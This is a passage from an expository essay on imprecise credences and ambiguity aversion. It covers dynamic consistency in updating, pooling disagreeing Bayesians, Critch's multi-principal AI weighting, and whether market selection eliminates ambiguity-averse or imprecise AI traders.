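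Before the draw, a maximin agent plans to bet on blue. This plan wins on blue or yellow, so it is worth 67 cents under every mixture, while a plan that wins on red or yellow may be worth only 33 cents.

Suppose the agent then hears "not yellow" and updates each member of its credal set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red now runs from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of blue from 0 to 2/3. The worst cases are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the agent bets on red. An agent that follows maximality doesn't reverse its preference this way. Under each member, the two bets rank the same way before and after the news, so both remain permitted.

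A trader can turn the reversal into a sure loss. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $1 on red or yellow. Before the draw, it will pay 20 cents to swap this for a ticket that pays $1 on blue or yellow. If it then hears "not yellow", it will pay another 20 cents to swap back, leaving it with its original ticket and 40 cents less. If the ball is yellow, both tickets pay $1, so the agent has lost the 20 cents it paid for the first swap.

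An agent that falls for this is called naive, because it doesn't foresee its change of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and plans around it. In the original game, it expects to bet on red, so it would pay up to 33 cents in advance to commit itself to blue. A resolute agent keeps its plan and pays nothing. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* sorts people in an economic experiment into these three types, and reports that more than half of all participants did not fit the hypothesis of Bayesian updating.

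### Updating without abandoning the plan

An agent can also avoid the reversal by changing how it updates. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines rules under which the agent imagines some payoff for the case that did not occur and counts it when judging its remaining options. To keep the agent to its plan, the imagined payoff has to be the one the plan would have produced. Kosoy has cited this paper as the source of the right update rule for infra-Bayesianism.

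In the urn game, that payoff is $1 on yellow. Let β be the prior probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, so that yellow has a probability of 2/3 − β. After hearing "not yellow", the agent assigns these values to its bets:

- Blue: β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3.
- Red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is 1/3 in the worst case.

The agent bets on blue, as planned, and its credal set has lost no members. If yellow had paid nothing, the worst cases would be 0 for blue and 1/3 for red, so the agent would have planned to bet on red and then done so. Two agents with the same credal set and evidence can therefore bet differently because of a prize that neither can still win.

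The choice of imagined payoff affects whether the agent keeps to its plans. Gilboa and Schmeidler also define a maximum likelihood rule, which keeps only the members of the set that gave the observed event the highest probability. Where this rule and the imagined-payoff approach both apply, the rule corresponds to always imagining the best possible payoff. On hearing "not yellow", the agent would keep only the mixture with no yellow balls. It would then have sharp credences of 1/3 in red and 2/3 in blue, and would bet on blue even when yellow paid nothing and it had planned to bet on red. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, count this rule among those that lead agents to abandon their plans. Reducing the set to one probability function after the news therefore does not guarantee that the agent will keep to its earlier plans.

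Hanany and Klibanoff characterise update rules that do keep maximin agents to their plans, and that work by applying Bayes' rule to only part of the credal set. Their example uses the same urn with different colours, and the agent gives blue a prior probability between 1/4 and 5/12. If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and updates the whole set, red's probability is between 4/9 and 4/7. To follow its plan, the agent can use only the probabilities for red from 1/2 to 4/7 if yellow pays nothing, and those from 4/9 to 1/2 if yellow pays $1.

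A sharp credence of exactly 1/2 can't support the agent's plans in both games. Hanany and Klibanoff show this by adding a third option that pays 19/36 of a dollar, about 53 cents, whether the ball is red or blue. The agent's plans don't change, but an agent with a credence of 1/2 would now take the 53 cents, since each bet is worth only 50. To keep its plans, the agent would have to give red a probability of at least 19/36 in one game and at most 17/36 in the other, which no single updated credence can do. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, by the same economists, extends consistent updating beyond maximin to other ways of disliking ambiguity.

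### Which designs would last

A sufficiently capable maximin agent that updated each member of its credal set separately would have a clear motive to change, because it could foresee abandoning its plans. It could fix this by committing to those plans or by adopting a consistent update rule, and keep the set either way. It would then carry out whichever policy had the highest worst-case value at the start. No successor could look better to it from that starting point, though a sharp successor might do equally well if its prior happened to suit the particular problem.

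A sharp successor can also look worse. Suppose the agent's credences in H run from 0.1 to 0.8, and it expects a single offer of a $1 ticket on H for 30 cents. A successor with a credence of 0.45 would buy the ticket, which has an expected loss of 20 cents at a credence of 0.1. Neither a maximin agent nor Bewley's agent would build this successor. If the agent instead expected both of Elga's bets, the sharp successor would earn a sure $5, but so would a successor that kept the credal set and followed a plan to accept both.

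An agent that applies the veto rule without looking ahead won't notice what it misses, so whether it changes depends on its makers. They could make it look ahead or give it a single prior, which is simpler to build because the agent then doesn't need to remember past plans and offers. How much the makers gain from either change depends on how well they can predict which offers the agent will get.

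An agent that follows maximality and keeps its plans does not need a single prior and would not set out to make its credences sharp, but it might let its makers do so. Thornley concedes that an agent with a preferential gap between two options has no evident reason to preserve the gap, because acquiring a preference would not lead it to choose anything it now considers worse.

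## Imprecision from combining Bayesians who disagree

A system can lack a single prior even when each of its parts has one. Suppose two AI agents manage a shared account that trades only when both expect the trade to be profitable. One has a credence of 0.2 in H and the other has a credence of 0.8. If a ticket pays $1 when H is true, the account will buy it for less than 20 cents and sell it for more than 80 cents, but won't trade at any price in between. The same can happen in an ensemble, where a program combines the answers of several models, or in an AI that serves several people.

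The pair trades like Bewley's agent with credences from 0.2 to 0.8. It also misses the same gains, because it turns down Elga's bets A and B when offered them one at a time.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give a reason to accept this. Under a unanimity rule, no member has to join a trade it expects to lose money on. In their example, Lisa and Stan are buying a used car together. Lisa would pay at most $6,000, while Stan would pay the asking price of $9,999. If they compromise on $8,000, Lisa expects a loss, and an appraiser proves her right. But if Stan had been right, they would have missed a bargain by holding out for Lisa's price.

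### Members who share their aims

Members who want the same things and differ only in their beliefs can act on one prior without overriding any preference they all share. They can use linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of their credences, as a single agent can do with its models. If every member prefers one option to another, that option also has higher expected utility under the pooled prior, because the pooled expected utilities are weighted averages of the members' own. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that, by a theorem of the economist Philippe Mongin, no other way of producing a single prior guarantees that shared preferences are preserved.

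Averaging also improves accuracy. In another of their examples, three people guess the weight of a marrow at 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it weighs 91. The squared error of their average guess is about 22, while the average of their squared errors is about 31. Whenever the guesses differ, their average has a smaller squared error than a guess picked at random would have on average.

The two agents with the shared account may still not want to adopt the pool. With equal weights, its credence in H is 0.5, so it accepts bet A when A is offered alone, which the second agent expects to lose $5. As with the contract that completes preferences, both agents gain from committing to it only if each expects a favourable mix of future offers.

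### Members who differ in both beliefs and aims

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered groups whose members agree on all probabilities. He showed that if such a group maximises expected utility and respects its members' shared preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The result doesn't carry over to groups whose members disagree about probabilities.

To see why, give the two agents separate accounts and let each care only about its own. They consider a private bet. The first agent pays the second $1 if H is true, the second pays the first $1 if H is false, and each pays a fee of 10 cents. Each agent thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so each expects to gain

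0.8 × $0.90 − 0.2 × $1.10 = $0.50.

Suppose the pair acts as a single Bayesian that values a dollar equally in either account. Together, the two accounts lose 20 cents on the bet whether or not H is true, so this Bayesian rejects the bet whatever its credence in H, even though both agents want it. Giving one agent's dollars more weight doesn't remove the conflict, because the agents can design another bet whose stakes offset the weights. It disappears only if one agent's weight is zero, and the group then has to adopt the other agent's credences too.

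Three theorems make this general:

- Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) looked for a method that would derive the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities, and its utilities from their utilities. They wanted it to work for any combination of members, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one member a dictator. They proved that no such method exists.
- Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) studied two Bayesians who differ in both probabilities and utilities. They found that no Bayesian compromise respects all the strict preferences the two share, apart from simply adopting one person's position.
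- Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a similar result for a single fixed group, so the difficulty doesn't come from asking one method to handle every possible group. The theorem assumes that the members' probabilities and utilities are sufficiently independent of one another. If the group must share every unanimous strict preference, one member dictates. Under a stronger condition, the group must also prefer an option that some members prefer and the rest consider equally good. Even a dictatorship fails this condition, since the dictator may be indifferent where others are not.

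Mongin's independence assumption matters, because compromises can exist when some members' views are averages of the others'. But relaxing other assumptions doesn't help much. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, Seidenfeld and colleagues let the value of a prize depend on the state of the world, but still found that a compromise between two Bayesians requires very restrictive conditions. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to members who perceive ambiguity. The impossibility arises even if their perceptions are similar, as long as one member's most plausible belief differs slightly from the others'.

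### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The theorems assume that a group should respect every preference its members share. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) challenge this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so he values the duel at at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. If both thought the chances were even, each would value it at −2. They agree only because their opposed aims and opposed beliefs cancel out. Mongin (2016) called this "spurious unanimity" in a paper written in 1997.

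Gilboa and colleagues argue that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, though they don't claim that the duel should be stopped. They propose a weaker condition, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options only when all members are indifferent and agree on the probability of every outcome of both options. Assuming that events can be divided into ever less probable parts, they prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are linear combinations of the members' probabilities and utilities, respectively. A dictatorship still satisfies the condition, but so do many fairer rules. The private bet on H is no longer a problem, because the two agents disagree about how probable H is.

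This seems the right response if at least one member must be mistaken. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) apply this reasoning to trade. An exchange based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but one based on incompatible beliefs suggests an error. They count a trade as an improvement only if some single belief would make it attractive to everyone involved. The private bet fails this test because no credence in H makes both agents expect to win.

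Members can also agree on probabilities for bad reasons. In a three-horse race adapted from an example in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), two people start with equal credences in all three horses. One learns that horse 1 will lose, and the other learns that horse 2 will lose. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half, so both are indifferent between a ticket on horse 3 and a ticket that pays if either of the others wins. The 2004 condition requires the group to be indifferent too, although the two pieces of information together show that horse 3 will win. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same objection, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance. Members of such a group should share what they know before they combine anything.

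### How pooled credences respond to evidence

A group that settles on a single prior also has to decide how to respond when it learns something. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two racegoers, Daniel and Fang, who disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. Suppose Daniel's credence that she won is 0.9 and Fang's is 0.3. Daniel's credence that she will win today, given that she won yesterday, is 0.2, and Fang's is 0.8. They then read that she won yesterday.

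One way to combine them is linear pooling with equal weights. Another is geometric pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each possibility, takes a root and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A third is to keep the set of the members' probabilities. The table shows the group's credence that Sugar wins today.

| Method | Combine first, then learn the news | Learn the news first, then combine |
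|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Geometric pooling, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping the set | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The linear pool gives two answers because updating it by Bayes' rule changes the weights. A theorem of Howard Raiffa's shows that each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the member gave to the evidence. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Daniel and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for Fang, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The pool's credence is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that this shift in weight is sensible, since Daniel has just made the better prediction. The equal-weight answer of 0.5 doesn't reflect his better prediction.

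Shifting weights can make a pool treat two events as related even when all its members consider them unrelated. Bill and Sue disagree about a biased coin and about today's weather, but both consider the two unrelated. Bill gives heads 0.25 and rain 0.7, while Sue gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Their equal-weight pool starts with a credence of 0.425 in heads, and news of rain lowers it to about 0.38, because rain shifts weight toward Bill. Elkin and Pettigrew show that a bookmaker can make a sure profit of $52.50 from the pair using tickets that pay $1,000. This requires Bill and Sue to price some tickets from the pool and others as though the coin and the weather were unrelated. They would avoid the sure loss if they used the pool's probabilities for every ticket.

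Geometric pooling avoids the shift in weights but has a worse fault for a group that bets. Suppose Rodrigo and Stefan each give "no rain" a probability of 0.5. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and Stefan does the reverse. Pooling over these three possibilities gives "no rain" a probability of about 0.515. The group would therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no rain, though both members value it at 50 cents.

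### Keeping the set

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana argue that a group whose members have sharp credences often shouldn't have a single prior. They represent the group by the members' probability functions and all weighted averages of them. Updating a weighted average gives a weighted average of the members' updated functions, usually with different weights. Because the group keeps all the averages, the order of pooling and learning makes no difference in the table. The group's range for any proposition also depends only on the members' credences in that proposition. A method that gives the group a single prior can't have both properties and preserve unanimous opinions unless it simply adopts one member's prior. They extend the result about order to several other ways of updating in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*.

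The philosophical argument for representing a group by the set of its members' credences comes from Levi, who distinguished agreement at the start of an inquiry from agreement at its end. People who begin a joint investigation can rule out only what they all reject. Averaging their credences would be a compromise that no evidence yet supports. This is a good reason to keep the set while the group can still investigate, but a weaker one when it must act at once. The set also doesn't weight the members' credences. Elkin and Pettigrew note that one expert with an extreme credence can widen the group's range to include almost everything, and that it is unclear how to discount that expert.

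Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish pointed out that adding the averages causes a problem when the group's members also differ in their aims. An outlook that combines an average credence with an average utility function will reject the private bet on H. The group can avoid this by keeping only the two original outlooks, each with its own credences and aims, and choosing an option when both favour it.

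In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) work out which sets of probabilities a group can use when its members may be imprecise too. Suppose the French government thinks a European climate policy leaves a 10 to 50 per cent chance of 4°C of warming, and the British government thinks the chance is 40 to 60 per cent. If the European Commission must adopt every preference that both governments hold under all their probabilities, it can use only probabilities that both find plausible, from 40 to 50 per cent. The group is then more precise than either member. But if the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to ignore one government's interests. The same is true if the governments have different sharp credences, which is the earlier impossibility.

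Danan and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker rule that applies only where the members' aims coincide. Under this rule, the Commission may use a single probability or a range, anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) similarly limits society's set to weighted averages of its members' priors, so society adds no ambiguity beyond their disagreement.

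People with imprecise credences can have trouble deciding as a group even when their credal sets are identical. Suppose two people both have credences in H from 0.1 to 0.8. An option pays the first person $10 if H is true and costs them $5 if it is false. It costs the second person $4 if H is true and pays them $10 if it is false. Neither person prefers taking the option to leaving it. But their total payoff is $6 if H is true and $5 if it is false, so a group that adds up their dollars definitely prefers to take it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) requires the group to respect both its members' shared preferences and their shared reluctance to judge. It proves that a group can do this without a dictator only if the members whose interests count have the same single prior. Requiring the group to respect shared reluctance seems too strong here, because the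 two people could share the winnings and both come out ahead.

### An AI that serves people with different priors

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as nations or companies, who might build one AI to act for both. They have different aims and different beliefs, and each could build its own AI if they fail to agree. A policy for the joint AI is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party, by its own beliefs, without being worse for the other. If the AI can randomise, every such policy maximises

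w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility according to its own beliefs.

After each observation, the AI has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the observation. This is Raiffa's rule again. If two parties start with equal weights and gave an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25 after it occurs. Unlike a linear pool's weights, which determine only what the group believes, the weights in Critch's result also determine whose aims the AI serves.

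Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights could not do this, so at least one of them would expect less than 27. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the result as a correction to Harsanyi's theorem, with uses in contracts and treaties as well as robots.

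The policy is a bet between the parties, and it fails the no-betting test. Alice prefers it to an even split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob prefers it only if that chance is below one third. Critch defends the policy on practical grounds, arguing that parties who turn it down forgo mutual gains and may then prefer to build competing AIs. The argument assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should revise her own credence before betting. Critch also acknowledges that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

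If ten independent events occur, each of which the first party gave a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3, the weights reach 59,049 to 1 and the AI serves the first party almost exclusively. Each party accepted this risk because it expected to be the better predictor. The second party would then have good reason to want a new agreement, so the policy needs some way to bind both parties.

Critch proves that such an AI acts as though one hidden variable determined both how the world works and whose utility function is correct. In this formal sense, it has a single prior. But nobody believes in the hidden variable, and no single credence in H, combined with fixed values for the two parties, fits the AI's choices. With equal weights, it would arrange the private bet between the two agents even though the bet costs them 20 cents in every state.

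### When a group has reason to become one Bayesian

A group whose members share aims and can agree on starting weights has good reason to adopt one prior if it must act before investigating further. Many ensembles fit this description, because their designer gives every model the same task and can set the weights from past performance. Members who share beliefs but not aims can also act as one Bayesian by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

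People whose credences and utilities both differ have less reason to average them. By their own estimates, they can do better with an AI that settles bets between them than with one that uses the averages. A designer who thinks their disagreement is a mistake might still choose the averages, but they might then refuse to share the AI. The argument that capable agents develop sharp credences assumes that an agent that corrects its missed gains ends up with one prior. An AI built to Critch's specification would miss no gain that both its principals could foresee, and it would still have no single credence in H.

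## Whether market competition removes imprecise and ambiguity-averse agents

An agent that sees no reason to give up its credal set could still lose its money to rivals with sharp credences. According to the market selection hypothesis, trade moves wealth from people with inaccurate beliefs to people with accurate ones, until the second group holds almost all the wealth and its beliefs determine prices. If this is true of AI traders, competition might leave only those that act on a single, accurate probability.

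The best-known proofs use models in which traders save, consume and bet indefinitely. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that when traders have made every mutually beneficial trade, only their beliefs and patience determine who survives.

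### How a small error costs an investor its wealth

Suppose two investors bet repeatedly on a fair coin and reinvest all their wealth. Each wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible, so it maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) explains that an investor with this goal should divide its money in proportion to its credences. An investor with a credence of 0.4 in heads spends 40 per cent of its wealth on tickets that pay out on heads and 60 per cent on tickets that pay out on tails.

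Let the first investor act on the true chance of 0.5 and the second on 0.4. Both pay the same prices, so prices don't affect the ratio of their wealth. Each head multiplies the second investor's wealth, relative to the first's, by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Each tail multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The average change in its logarithm per round is

0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 1.2 ≈ −0.0204.

One head and one tail together multiply the ratio of the second investor's wealth to the first's by 0.96. After 100 rounds with 50 heads, the ratio is 0.96^50, or about 13 per cent, of its starting value. After 1,000 rounds with 500 heads, it is about a billionth of its starting value.

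The figure of 0.0204 is the relative entropy between the true chance and the one the investor acts on. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and for small errors it grows with the square of the error. An investor that acts on 0.4 loses half its relative wealth in about 34 rounds, but one that acts on 0.48 takes about 870.

This pressure differs from the one in Elga's argument. In these models, a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails together cost exactly what the pair is certain to pay, so nobody can buy both for 45 cents each. An imprecise agent therefore can't miss a sure gain. It falls behind its rivals only if its portfolio grows more slowly than theirs.

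Blume and Easley (2006) point out in *The Market Organism* that a market of such investors learns as a Bayesian does. The price of a ticket is the average of the investors' credences, weighted by wealth, and the wealth shares change by the same formula as a Bayesian's weights on its models. The price can therefore get less accurate. If two equally rich investors act on credences of 0.4 and 0.7, the price of a $1 ticket on heads starts at 55 cents. The first investor is closer to the truth and eventually takes nearly all the wealth, so the price moves to 40 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses any accuracy it gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

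### What the selection theorems assume

The first assumption is equal patience. When investors also consume some of their wealth, an inaccurate investor can make up for its errors by saving more. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln β − I,

where β is the trader's discount factor and I is the relative entropy of its beliefs. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes. With logarithmic utility, β is also the share of wealth the trader reinvests each period. An investor that acts on 0.4 and reinvests 97 per cent has an index of about −0.0509. An accurate one that reinvests 95 per cent has an index of about −0.0513, so the inaccurate investor eventually drives it out.

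The theorems also require complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible state of the world. If nobody offers a bet on some event, a trader with accurate beliefs about it may have no way to profit from them. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets the selection hypothesis can fail, and that traders' preferences as well as their beliefs can affect who survives.

Finally, total endowments must stay within fixed bounds. In an economy that grows fast enough, a trader's attitude to risk can also affect its survival.

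### Why maximin investors fall behind

In *Living with ambiguity*, Condie (2008) studied investors who follow maximin expected utility and compete with expected utility maximisers who know the true probabilities. According to Beker's (2016) summary in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, a maximin investor survives only if the true distribution is in the interior of their set of priors and they are completely insured, meaning that their consumption is the same in every state. Aggregate risk (variation in the economy's total output) makes this insurance expensive, because other investors charge for bearing the risk.

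A simplified example, in which investors look only one round ahead, shows why having the truth in the credal set isn't enough. Booms and slumps are equally likely, and total output is twice as large in a boom. Investors who know this and maximise expected log wealth spend half their money on tickets that pay $1 in a boom and half on tickets that pay $1 in a slump. If these investors hold nearly all the wealth, a boom ticket costs half as much as a slump ticket, because there are twice as many boom tickets.

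A small maximin investor with the same utility function, whose credences in a boom run from 0.4 to 0.6, now joins the market. It could guarantee its wealth by buying equal numbers of the two tickets, but boom tickets are so cheap that it gains by buying more of them even if the chance of a boom is only 0.4. Once it holds more boom tickets than slump tickets, its worst case is a 0.4 chance of a boom, so it divides its money exactly as an investor with a sharp credence of 0.4 would. It loses 0.0204 per round to its rivals, even though the true chance of a boom is at the centre of its credal set.

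If output in a boom is only 1.2 times as large as in a slump, the maximin investor buys equal numbers of both tickets and is completely insured for that round. It still loses about 0.004 per round, because slump tickets cost more than their chance of paying justifies. Insurance is free only when output is the same in both states. The maximin investor then keeps its share of wealth, but its rivals hold the same portfolio, so its imprecision has no effect on prices.

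The result depends on the decision rule as well as the credal set. Suppose the status quo of Bewley's agent is to own 1 per cent of every ticket on the market, and output doubles in a boom. Buying more boom tickets looks better on the credences in its set above 0.5, and selling some looks better on those below 0.5, so the agent does neither. It continues to own 1 per cent of total wealth, as an accurate rival with the same starting share would. Like an index fund, it holds a fixed share of everything, and as long as it does so and saves at the same rate as the others, nobody can take its wealth by predicting better. An imprecise agent can survive this way by declining to bet against the market, while an agent with the same credal set but a different decision rule vanishes because it pays for certainty.

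### Ambiguity-averse investors that drive out their rivals

Condie's maximin investors have an extreme form of ambiguity aversion. *Survival with ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2015) studies milder forms using the smooth ambiguity model. In this model, the curvature of a function φ represents dislike of uncertainty about which probability model is right. The consumers all have correct beliefs and the same discount factor. They can bet on the economy's output but not on which probability model generated it, because nobody observes which one did.

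If one model is drawn at the start and consumers can learn which one it is, the ambiguity disappears. Ambiguity-averse consumers then survive but have no effect on prices in the long run. They also survive without affecting prices if there is no aggregate risk. The interesting case has both aggregate risk and large ambiguity that learning can't remove because the model keeps changing.

The outcome then depends on how ambiguity aversion varies with utility. Absolute ambiguity aversion is −φ″/φ′, and prudence with respect to ambiguity is −φ‴/φ″. Consumers with constant or increasing ambiguity aversion vanish. But if aversion decreases as utility rises, and prudence is at least twice aversion, ambiguity-averse consumers survive with probability 1 and drive out expected utility maximisers with correct beliefs. The square root φ(y) = √y meets both conditions, because its aversion is 0.5/y and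 its prudence is 1.5/y. The exponential φ(y) = −e^(−λy) does not, because its aversion and prudence both equal λ.

In a working paper with the same title, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) explain the result by showing that an ambiguity-averse consumer acts like an expected utility maximiser with distorted beliefs and a different discount factor. For example, let φ be the square root, and suppose two equally weighted models give expected future utilities of 4 and 1, an unrealistically large gap that keeps the arithmetic simple. The slope of the square root is 0.25 at 4 and 0.5 at 1, so the consumer acts as if the worse model were twice as probable as the better one. If the chance of a boom is 0.6 under the better model and 0.4 under the worse one, the consumer acts as if it were about 0.467 instead of 0.5. This distortion puts the consumer at a disadvantage of about 0.002 per period.

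The consumer also saves more, because its effective discount factor is 1.125 times its actual one. This multiplier is the average slope of φ across the models, 0.375, divided by the slope at the certainty equivalent, 1/3. The certainty equivalent, here 2.25, is the sure utility the consumer values as much as its uncertain prospects. The multiplier adds ln 1.125 ≈ 0.118 to the survival index, far more than the distorted beliefs subtract. With an exponential φ, the multiplier is always 1, so the consumer gets no benefit to offset its distorted beliefs.

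Competition therefore need not eliminate ambiguity aversion. But these consumers survive because they save more, and an expected utility maximiser with the same higher discount factor would avoid the distortion and do even better. Each consumer also has a single second-order prior rather than a bare credal set. The prior gives every model an exact weight, and averaging the models gives a sharp and correct credence in a boom. The result is evidence that agents can survive without acting on their average credences, but not that agents with imprecise beliefs can survive.

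### Competition when every model is wrong

So far the imprecise or ambiguity-averse investor has faced a rival that knows the true probabilities. But a learner that is small relative to its world usually won't have the true model among those it considers. The table shows how much this can cost, giving each investor's wealth relative to that of an investor who knows the coin is fair, assuming they start equally rich, exactly half the tosses land heads, and any Bayesian starts with equal weight on its models.

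| How the investor forms its credence | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts on 0.48 | 92% | 0.03% |
| Bayesian with models 0.5 and 0.7 | 50% | 50% |
| Bayesian with every possible bias | 12% | 1.3% |
| Bayesian with models 0.4 and 0.7 | 6.5% | almost nothing |

The Bayesian whose short list of models includes the true one loses half its relative wealth while it learns, and loses no more after that. The Bayesian that considers every possible bias also converges to 0.5, but it loses wealth through its early errors and never catches up. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives only if the logarithm of its wealth never falls more than some fixed amount behind any rival's. Considering more possibilities is therefore a disadvantage against a rival whose short list happened to include the true model.

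The last row shows the opposite danger, in which a Bayesian's models are all wrong. The Bayesian settles on the closest model and keeps losing at a constant rate. Easley and colleagues show that its share of wealth falls toward zero when it competes with any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall from the best fixed portfolio shrinks to zero. They propose a hybrid that invests as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret learner, and switches to the learner's strategy if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

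In *Under-reaction*, Massari (2025) considers a simpler departure from Bayes' rule. After each observation, a Bayesian calculates new weights for its models. Massari's under-reacting investor moves only a fraction α of the way from its old weights to the new ones. Suppose two models put the chance of an event at 0.4 and 0.7, and the true chance is 0.5. The Bayesian settles on 0.4. With α = 0.2, the under-reacting investor never settles on either model, and its forecast is between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time. Its forecasts are more accurate on average, so it drives the Bayesian out of the market. In this example, an under-reacting investor with any α below 2/3 would do so.

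Massari also proves that the under-reacting investor never vanishes against a Bayesian with the same models and prior, whatever sequence of events occurs. If both have logarithmic utility and start equally rich, the under-reacting investor's consumption, as a fraction of the Bayesian's, never falls below the smallest prior weight raised to the power 1/α. For two equally weighted models and α = 0.2, this lower bound is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent.

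The Bayesian could instead spread its prior over every chance between 0.4 and 0.7. Massari replies that this slows learning when one of the original models is right, and that some models, such as a regression and a forest of decision trees, can't easily be blended into a continuous family. The Bayesian would also see no reason to make the change, since it is certain that one of its models is true. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that the forecast converges to the best fixed mixture of the models if α shrinks at a suitable rate. Raising each model's likelihood to a fixed power does not have this effect.

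But under-reaction isn't always best. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) compares under-reaction with Bayesian learning, a Bayesian learner that remembers only the latest observation, and a rule that averages past forecasts. When each outcome is independent of the last and the true chance is a mixture of the models, enough under-reaction or averaging gives an advantage. When each outcome depends on the previous one, the short-memory learner can win.

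For example, suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of repeating its last result, and a learner has models of 0.3 and 0.7 with equal prior weights. If it remembers only the last toss, it gives heads a probability of 0.58 after a head and 0.42 after a tail. An averaging rule that settles on 0.5 misses the pattern, and after 100 rounds the ratio of its wealth to the short-memory learner's is typically about a seventh of what it was at the start. Bottazzi and colleagues find no general ranking of the four rules. The rules they find that survive any kind of error need information about everyone else in the market.

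These results weaken the case that competition favours Bayesian updating, but not the case that it favours acting on sharp credences, because every learner in them turns its models into one forecast per round. The under-reacting investor is sharp in the behavioural sense, since Massari shows that its forecasts over a whole sequence fit a single prior. The models in that prior are strange, though, because they change with the history of outcomes.

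### How far the models apply to AI agents

Automated trading is the closest match. Easley and colleagues note that algorithms now dominate many stock exchanges, and an algorithm that places thousands of independent bets a day could lose its capital through errors too small to matter to a human investor. But this pressure applies only to bets that are settled. Credal sets are likely to be widest for questions such as the long-run effects of a pause in AI development, where markets don't exist or would take decades to pay out. An agent could therefore develop sharp credences about next week's prices while remaining imprecise about these long-run questions.

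Ambiguity-averse consumers can survive by saving more, but AI traders may not have that option. An AI that manages someone else's money doesn't usually decide how much of the profit to spend. If its owner withdraws the same share from every account, an ambiguity-averse AI gains nothing from wanting to save more, while its distorted choices still put it at a disadvantage.

Developers with plenty of past data can also identify and replace a weak agent long before it runs out of money, but a short test may mislead them. In 100 rounds with a fair coin, an investor that acts on a probability of 0.4 finishes ahead of one that acts on 0.5 about 14 per cent of the time. In 1,000 rounds, this happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time. After finding a weak agent, a developer might retrain its beliefs, or change only its decision rule and keep its credal set. Users may also choose an agent for its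 price, speed or caution, and a customer who mainly wants to avoid large losses might prefer a maximin agent whose wealth grows more slowly.

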